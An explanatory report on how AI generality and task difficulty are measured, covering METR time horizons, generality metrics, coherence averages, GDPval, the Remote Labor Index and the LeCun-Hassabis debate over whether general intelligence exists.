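ADeLe's demand levels represent the share of people who could answer a question, but researchers use them to predict where machines will fail. This works only if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines. Measures of generality rely on a similar assumption. Generality is how evenly a system succeeds across tasks of equal difficulty, not how high it scores, so measuring it requires first deciding which tasks are equally difficult.

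### Easy questions that models got wrong

Before ADeLe, some of the same researchers had compared human and machine difficulty directly. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. The researchers asked people how likely an average person was to fail various questions, and used the answers to put all five kinds of task on one scale from 0 to 100. A sum's position on the scale depended on how many times the solver had to carry, and an anagram's on its number of letters.

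The models clearly did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, except for BLOOM models on sums. But they made mistakes even on the easiest questions, where no LLaMA model got 60% right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and it was almost fully reliable only on science questions of up to medium difficulty.

These models date from 2020 to 2023, and the study left out any that used tools or extended reasoning, so its percentages do not describe current systems. But Google DeepMind's November 2026 test of simple questions showed that the problem had not disappeared.

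*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows that a model can fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of new, randomly scrambled grids. But when it received a grid one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a grid that was already in order.

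Only about one in three million randomly scrambled grids is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training examples probably included none. People find a puzzle easier when fewer moves remain, whereas this model did best on grids that resembled its training examples. The experiment shows how human and machine difficulty can diverge, but not how often they do, because commercial models are trained on far more varied data.

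### People and models on one scale

Most people solve nearly all the ARC puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC. No single ability score per test-taker can reproduce both results, because a test-taker with a higher score should do better on every test, apart from chance.

An analysis from September 2026 tackled this problem with an extended version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. To fit people and models on one scale, the analysts first left out eight benchmarks that people find easy. They then restored those benchmarks and gave each test-taker four abilities, with each benchmark drawing on a weighted sum of the four. This version predicted withheld scores much better than a single scale did. The analysts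 named the four dimensions after the benchmarks most closely tied to them:

| Dimension | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | About level with skilled generalists |
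| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, as recent models had no scores |

The analysts attribute the models' lead in science mostly to broad recall rather than research skill. The experts may no longer lead in fluid intelligence, given the ARC-AGI-2 contest results in December.

The evidence for exactly four dimensions is weak. The data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different dimensions until the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average adults in fluid intelligence.

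The case for more than one dimension is stronger, and it rests largely on including people in the analysis. In Zhu's data, a single component accounted for most of the variance among AI systems.

### Human time as a yardstick

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by the time a task takes a skilled person. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In METR's original analysis, the chance p that a system completes a task of length t follows

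log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here α depends on the system's ability, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. The horizon is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero. With a β of 0.6 and a horizon of one hour, a system has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour one.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

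Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and compared these estimates with the time people had needed. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI too, but difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that took people 2 minutes and those that took 30. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

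Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model uses the same order of task difficulty for all AI systems, so it can't show whether a task that is easy for one system is hard for another. The NeuroCognition study compared models separately and found that only the two strongest had an order of difficulty similar to people's. This suggests that human and machine difficulty may become more alike as models improve, but two models are very little evidence for a trend.

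The human times are also uncertain. METR usually had only about four attempts per task, and for 29% of the tasks it relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for these problems changes the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves are less certain. If the recorded times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a horizon measured at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

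Estimates of long time horizons are especially imprecise because METR has had few very long tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Even an exact measure of how long a task takes a person would not show what kind of work it involves. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely by kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

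With the β of 0.6 used above, tasks would have to be about 16 times as long for success to fall from 79% to 25%. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of task may differ in length, and OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents.

Tasks that require judgement show a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a program can check the answer, which may explain why tasks that take a person equally long can differ so much in difficulty for a model.

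### Capability and spread

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, defined separate measures of how capable a system is and how general it is. Both start from a curve of the system's success rate, ψ(h), at each level of difficulty h. Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

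The other measure also uses the difficulty of the tasks the system solves. With M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, the spread is

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

and generality is 1/S. The spread is zero when a system solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it. Three invented systems, tested on difficulties from 0 to 10, all have the same capability:

| System | Capability | M | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
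| Solves everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves half the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Solves nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | −1 |

For a system with the same success rate c at every level up to q, the paper gives the shortcut S = q√(c(1 − c)). For the second system this is 10 × √0.25, or 5, which agrees with the table.

The last column puts generality on a scale from −1 to 1, so that researchers can compare results across tests that measure difficulty in different units. As printed, the paper's formula takes the square root of a negative number for the first system, so the intended calculation must be to take the root of the absolute value and then restore the minus sign.

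The variance of a system's scores between tasks is a simpler measure of generality, but it can give the wrong answer. In an example from the paper, two agents both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first agent fails every question in one subject, but its scores are similar on every task because those questions are spread across the tasks. The second agent does well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, so its scores vary a lot. The first agent therefore looks more general by variance, although the second scores higher on the new measure.

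Generality also determines how well a single capability score predicts a system's results. If two systems are fully general on the same scale of difficulty, the more capable one solves every task that the other solves, and its score is enough to predict which tasks it will fail. The same score predicts much less for a system with a large spread.

Like an ADeLe profile, these measures can describe a single system regardless of which other models are in the sample, but only if the difficulty scale is based on the tasks themselves and not on who took them.

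### Results for people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to a wide range of existing data:

| Test | Test-takers | Basis of difficulty | Mean generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Structure of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the rule | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Distorted pictures | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Type and amount of distortion | 0.54 | 0.92 |
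| Remembering smells | 10 rats | Number of smells | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Results of the group | 0.74 | 0.13 |

The letter series come from Hernández-Orallo's C-test. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions reached high capability on it but were less general than most people. They solved difficult series of the type they were built for but failed simple ones that followed another pattern.

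People were the most capable and most general group on the distorted pictures. People and macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest pictures, but none of the neural networks did. But in another comparison, based on a simple reinforcement learning environment, Q-learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

In memory tests, rats' success declined gradually as the number of smells increased, although researchers often assume that a rat copes with up to a certain number and then fails. The decline began well before any such limit and continued well beyond it, so knowing a rat's capability and the number of smells was little help in predicting whether it would succeed on a given trial.

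The averages in the table don't rank species by generality. A low average may mean that the test-takers are uneven, or that the difficulty scale suits them badly. The orangutans scored high partly because their own results determined which tasks counted as hard.

On most tests, generality did not fall as capability rose, and the researchers take this as evidence against Spearman's law of diminishing returns. But that law is about correlations between tests across a population, while this measure describes one system's successes and failures. The results therefore don't show whether the general factor weakens among stronger AI models, as Krakauer proposed.

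### Averages that penalise weak spots

Another way to measure unevenness needs no curve, only a score for each ability. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets excellent mathematics hide a complete lack of memory. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages:

average = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the n scores, and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It is undefined at p = 0, where the geometric mean replaces it. For scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.70, the geometric mean is 0.52, and the harmonic mean is 4 / (3/0.9 + 1/0.1), or 0.30. Fourati's coherence score is the average of the formula's results over all values of p from −1 to 1, or about 0.51 in this example.

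Applied to the ten domain scores from "A Definition of AGI", the method lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.)

Most of the drop for GPT-5 comes from its score of zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero, whatever the other nine scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, but the choice of number has a large effect. If a zero counted as 1% instead, GPT-5's coherence score would be about 36%.

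Fourati also imagines a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. The ordinary average rises by only 3 points, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. A developer could therefore greatly raise a model's geometric mean by adding saved notes, so the rules about outside memory would matter even more than they do for the ordinary average.

Fourati supports the 24% figure for GPT-5 by noting that it is closer than the 58% figure to the model's ARC-AGI-2 scores, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the percentages measure different things. A harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely they matched.

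The method has a more basic problem when the tests differ in difficulty, because a low score on a very hard test need not be a sign of uneven ability. Fourati's second example, a set of 17 ordinary benchmarks, has this problem. Suppose the first two invented systems from the table above take ten tests of increasing difficulty. The system that solves everything up to level 5 scores 100% on five tests and zero on the other five, so its harmonic mean is zero. The system that solves half of everything scores 50% on all ten, so its harmonic mean is 50%. The second system therefore gets the higher coherence score, although the first is perfectly general by the 2021 measure.

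This objection applies less to the ten domains of "A Definition of AGI", because Hendrycks and colleagues based their pass marks on a well-educated adult. A low score in a domain therefore means the system falls short of a human standard, which is what Fourati wants to penalise. But any flaws in those pass marks also affect the method.

### Whose difficulty to use

The 2021 measure accounts for difficulty explicitly, but its results depend on how difficulty is rated. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with 419 programs that sort irises into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. They first rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species. On this scale, more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32. When they instead rated each flower by how many steps a decision tree needed to classify it, the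 correlation became 0.11. The new scale also changed which program ranked as most capable and which as most general, although every program's answers were the same.

Replacing a human scale with a machine one can have a much larger effect. Suppose a model fails the five levels of tasks that people find easiest and solves the five they find hardest. On the human scale, it matches the third system in the table and has the lowest possible generality. If the order of difficulty for machines is exactly the reverse, the same answers match the first system and give it perfect generality. Bhatia's puzzle solver comes close to this case. Its performance looks very uneven when difficulty is measured by the number of moves to the solution, but fairly consistent when difficulty is measured by how rarely similar grids occur in its training data.

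Ranking tasks by how often the system being tested solves them would make almost any system look general, because its failures would count as hard by definition. Using other models' results avoids this problem, but the ranking would then depend on which models were sampled and would hide any weakness they all share. A measure based on the task itself, such as the complexity of the rule in a letter series, avoids both problems, but researchers have such measures for only a few kinds of task.

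A human scale of difficulty is the most useful one for deciding what work to give an AI system, because people judge from their own experience which tasks should be safe to hand over. When Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked people to check models' answers, they found very few kinds of question on which people rarely accepted a wrong answer as correct. These included easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, in which wrong answers are easy to spot.

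## Coverage of paid work as a measure: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

People who give work to an AI system mostly want to know whether it will do the job. A well-known definition of AGI, in OpenAI's charter, is also based on work: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A tester can apply this definition by listing the tasks people are paid to do and counting how many the system does better, without having to define intelligence or identify the abilities that make it up. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the charter to 2018 and describes the company's newer principles as more concerned with the present.

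In this wording, "most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours they take or the wages they earn, and "humans" could mean average adults or specialists. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, were designed to measure how much paid work AI can do. The best AI system on each matched or beat professionals on almost half of the tasks in GDPval and 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

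### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, looking in each for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were done on a computer. GPT-4o classified the tasks, which came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

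Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 GDPval tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to compile a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' notes. The published results come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Half of these take a professional five hours or more.

For grading, another expert in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes. Two experts agreed on the better piece 71% of the time.

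Graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the best result of any model tested. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, and the older GPT-4o had 12.5%. Claude was stronger on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and following instructions.

A 39% win rate saves less time than it might seem to. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and a professional took 404, so the model was 90 times as fast. But someone has to check the result, which took 109 minutes, and redo the work when it isn't good enough. The expected time is then

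4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times as fast as doing the task without AI. With GPT-4o, the same procedure was slower than working alone.

Scores on GDPval rose quickly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. With that many ties, a system exactly as good as the experts would score 57%, so GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly ahead of them on these tasks. However, about 5% of the tasks had become easier with time. For example, one asks for an analysis of the energy market in early 2025, which a model can now look up.

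Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the public tasks. Gemini 3 Pro picks the better of two models' answers, and the results determine each model's Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. The comparisons don't include human work, so the ratings show which model is ahead but not whether any of them matches a professional. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 led the ranking and beat GPT-5.2 by a wide margin.

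### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects that freelancers had completed, most of them for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it together (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work and kept 240 projects in 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork. Each project consists of the client's brief, any input files and the freelancer's finished work, such as an animated advertisement, floor plan, product design or web game. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though half took under 12 hours.

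Three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The work passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a "reasonable client" would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate:

| AI system, October 2025 | Automation rate | Value of completed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
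| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 |

Each of these percentages represents two to six projects, too few to rank the systems reliably. Some failures were basic, such as delivering corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful grading because nearly every project failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every AI result that had passed, which is a better safeguard.

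The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer scores on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's score represents 38 successful projects, and given sampling error, its true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. The top score on Scale AI's RLI leaderboard was also 15.8% in July 2026. The July leaderboard predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so current systems probably do better.

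Part of the sixfold rise comes from a better harness. The first agents had an hour and a budget of $30 per project. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would. Their budget was $50, except for Fable 5, which had $150, not far below the median project cost of $200.

The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human evaluators passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 illustrated a floor plan with an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this. The results suggest that rankings based on an AI judge, such as GDPval-AA's, are more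 trustworthy than absolute scores from such a judge.

### Why the results differ so much

A common explanation is that long projects consist of many linked steps. If a project has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time and one mistake ruins the whole, the chance of finishing is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An agent that looks reliable on single tasks would then fail most projects. A 29-hour project is about as long as four GDPval tasks, so GPT-5's 39% success rate on those tasks would imply a 2.3% success rate on projects (0.39⁴), close to its actual 1.7%.

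But the same calculation fails for the next model, GPT-5.2. It scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting, which predicts about 25% on the Remote Labor Index, where it actually scored 2.5%. The Remote Labor Index run used a lower reasoning setting, though this is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

Project length also does not predict which projects agents complete. If the number of steps grew in proportion to the hours, a system that completed 16% of ten-hour projects would complete less than 0.1% of forty-hour ones. The Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, which is why it does not calculate time horizons from the index. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. On GDPval, by contrast,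 win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The number of steps may therefore matter a good deal within one kind of work, while differences between kinds of work may hide the effect in a mixed collection.

An agent is also more likely to finish a task with many steps if it can find its own mistakes. Suppose a worker agent gets each step right 90% of the time. If a reviewing agent catches half the errors and the worker fixes them, the success rate per step rises to 95%, and the chance of finishing ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. The Center for AI Safety found its reviewing agent especially useful.

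The kind of output probably explains more of the gap than length does. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as text or office files. Most Remote Labor Index projects require visual or audio work, which agents were weak at checking. The agents' early successes were largely in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

The acceptance standard can greatly change a score. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 29% of ratings, the experts called the model's work "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23% they preferred it to the professional's, and in almost half they found it usable but weaker. Counting all usable work as a success would raise GPT-5's score from 39% to roughly 80%. However, both benchmarks compare AI work with a professional's, so their written standards alone do not explain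 such a large gap between their scores.

The amount of information supplied does not explain the difference in scores either, because both benchmarks give the agent everything it needs and little else. In this respect, both are easier than an office job. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried GDPval prompts less than half as long, which left out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham describe a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, with tasks from banking, consulting and law that take experts about two hours. Its folders contain many irrelevant files. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below GDPval's 74%, even though the tasks are shorter. The irrelevant files may be one reason, but the designers had also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

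### Weighting the tasks

Even with complete agreement on which tasks a system can do, the total depends on how the tasks count. Suppose a freelance landscape designer has this working week, and an AI system can do the first two kinds of work but not the others:

| Work | Jobs per week | Hours | Pay per hour | AI can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and quotes | 20 | 5 | $20 | Yes |
| Planting lists | 10 | 10 | $30 | Yes |
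| Garden drawings | 4 | 15 | $40 | No |
| Visits to clients | 2 | 10 | $80 | No |

The system covers 50% of the kinds of work, 83% of the jobs (30 of 36), 38% of the hours (15 of 40) and 22% of the pay ($400 of $1,800). Under the charter's definition, it does "most" of the work when measured by number of jobs, but well under half when measured by hours or pay.

The Remote Labor Index data show the same effect. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money. GPT-5 completed one fewer project than Grok 4, but the projects it completed were worth more.

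GDPval chose its occupations by wages but gave each one the same number of tasks, so an occupation with a small workforce counts as much in the overall score as one that employs millions. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks by share of GDP. They argue that many tasks cannot justify the price of the best models, so a benchmark for those models should concentrate on the fields where they will matter most. Their benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to compare expensive models, but it does not measure how much of the economy's work AI can do.

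Mazeika and colleagues offer another weighting, autoflation, which measures how much the total cost of the fixed set of projects falls when each is done by a person or an AI, whichever is cheaper. If three projects cost $100, $300 and $600 and an AI can do only the first, for $10, the total falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%. A project that an AI can do, but only at a higher cost than a person, would raise the automation rate but not autoflation.

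### AI on real jobs

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his job to AI, and it failed every task. A larger test in October gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant context and use the tools, as employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) concludes that AI could "not yet" automate the organisation's work.

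The 65% average includes partial credit, so it is not the share of tasks that the models finished. A research article with sound data and a wrong conclusion, for example, earns partial credit but cannot be published. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the company's next models under the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". The same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that six models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were then at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

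This is better evidence about a whole job than either benchmark provides, because the context was real and the employer set the standard. But eleven tasks from one research organisation cannot represent paid work in general, and an employer that specialises in studying AI may be unusually good at spotting AI mistakes.

Usage data cover far more work but show less about quality. The best-known example is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the share of people using AI almost every day has more than doubled. Such figures can show that people find AI worth using for a task, which no benchmark can. But someone who rewrites a chatbot's draft of a contract leaves the same kind of record as someone who sends it unchanged. A task may also be missing from the records because nobody has tried using AI for it,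 or an employer or regulator forbids it. For this reason, Patwardhan and colleagues regard usage as a lagging indicator, and compare AI with electricity, which took decades to spread through the economy.

### Work outside the lists

Both benchmarks omit large parts of the economy. GDPval includes no manual work, and its tasks do not require talking to anyone, using a company's own software or handling personal data. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring and project management because they involve clients or colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system could score 100% on the index and still do worse than people on the kinds of work they excluded.

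Some of these exclusions exist because the work is hard to test, but the definition itself leaves out unpaid work. Care counts as economically valuable when a nurse is paid to provide it, but the same care from an unpaid daughter doesn't count, though it requires the same abilities. A measure based on wages therefore partly reflects how a society organises its work.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI more narrowly, as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition, but notes that the definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks.

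Jobs also change once AI does part of them. If the landscape designer hands over her emails and planting lists, she gains 15 hours and may spend four of them checking the results, which was not on her original list of tasks. If she fills the other hours with more client visits, the AI system that covered 38% of her old hours covers none of her new ones. Brand and Burnham similarly expect that if models reach the maximum score on these benchmarks, professionals will spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

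The work that clients want can also change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were combining skills in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that clients wanted before this shift. A fixed list of projects is useful for comparing models over time, but the share of it that AI can do gradually becomes a worse guide to the share of current work that AI can do.

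### Narrow tools in combination

A system can get a high coverage score without being general. A developer could build one program for logos, another for floor plans and so on, then add a menu that sends each project to the right one. If the programs were good enough, the bundle could score close to 100% on the Remote Labor Index, just as enough special-purpose routines could pass Bringsjord and Schimanski's list of tests.

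In the first tests for the Remote Labor Index, agents could already call separate models for pictures, speech and video. Brand and Burnham note that an agent that used a video model inherited its faults, such as garbled lettering. The score therefore reflects the whole product, not just the language model, as with the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses.

Mazeika and colleagues answer with the example of the calculator, which replaced people whose job was to do sums but could not do the other work they retrained for. They argue that an AI able to do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have general cognitive skills, and could therefore take on new jobs as they appeared. The argument depends mostly on the condition about overfitting, because the bundle of narrow programs does not meet it. Keeping 230 of the 240 projects private stops developers from training on those projects, but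 not from building a tool for each category.

Whole projects would be harder for a bundle than single tasks, because something has to read the brief, divide up the work and notice when the parts do not fit together. Doing this for any brief takes some general ability. Developers could test for it by giving an unchanged system kinds of work that nobody had prepared it for. These could come from the 41 Upwork categories that the Remote Labor Index does not cover. The index excludes some of them, such as back-end programming, only because evaluators could not easily judge the results in a web browser.

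## The dispute over whether general capability is one quantity

Whether a bundle of narrow tools could count as general depends on what "general" means, which two leading AI researchers publicly argued about in December 2025. Their disagreement bears on whether general capability is one quantity that a system can have more or less of.

### What LeCun and Hassabis said

Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his objection that people use the term for human-level intelligence, when human intelligence is highly specialised. People are terrible at chess, for example, because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. He also argues, as quoted in Fast Company (2025), that we seem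 general to ourselves because we judge by the problems we can think of, but "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. But he called a system general if its design could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thought brains and today's large AI models roughly qualify. On chess, he found it more remarkable that people had invented the game at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

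LeCun and three co-authors answered him in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They use Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence, success across all computable environments, and argue that people have neither that nor the ability to learn every computable task. Human brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

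Every system, whether a person, a chess program or a language model, can do practically none of all possible tasks. For example, each rule for sorting pictures made of 50 black or white dots into two groups can count as a task. There are 2⁵⁰ such pictures, about 1.1 quadrillion, and a typical rule is a random list with one yes or no for each picture. Storing one list would take about 280 times the memory of a trillion-parameter model at four bits per parameter.

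Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault. Given unlimited time and memory, a program that tried every possible program in turn would solve any solvable task whose answers it could check. His standard therefore does not distinguish a brain from a hopelessly slow search. A usable measure has to lie between the two standards, with realistic limits on time and memory and a chosen range of tasks.

### No free lunch

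The mathematical argument in LeCun's paper relies on the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s. According to one of them, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on unseen cases across every possible problem.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. We learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and we want to know what it does to 0. The obvious guess is that it leaves every number alone, which gives 0. But another rule also fits:

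x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19

The product is zero for all three known cases. For 0 it is −352, and adding 19 × 19 = 361 gives 9. There are 19¹⁶ rules that fit the three cases, and exactly 1/19 of them give each possible answer for 0. If all rules are equally likely, every guess is equally likely to be right, so the examples don't help.

LeCun and his co-authors conclude that a truly general system is not feasible. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes more narrowly that learning can be general only relative to some distribution of tasks.

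The usual reply is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies the uniform assumption as the weak point, because it makes the training data worthless as evidence from the start. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add experimental support. At most one random string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, whereas real datasets compress a great deal. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, as pictures and gave them to networks designed for images. The networks still generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure. Language models assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones, even before any training.

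Ebtekar and colleagues think this reply is incomplete. Past problems being simple does not prove that the next one will be, because the same theorem applies to learning from past problems. They imagine creatures that each follow one fixed rule and survive only if they respond correctly to 4, then 8, then 11. If the first generation contained every possible rule equally often, only one in 19 of the creatures that survived these three tests would pass a fourth. Evolution therefore could not have produced a useful bias without some bias to begin with.

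They answer by favouring short programs that can draw on all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do much better than this ideal method only if its code contains extra information about the data. The method cannot be computed. Hutter, who helped devise the universal intelligence formula, works at Google DeepMind, so he is not a neutral judge of his employer's side of the argument, though this does not affect whether the proof is valid.

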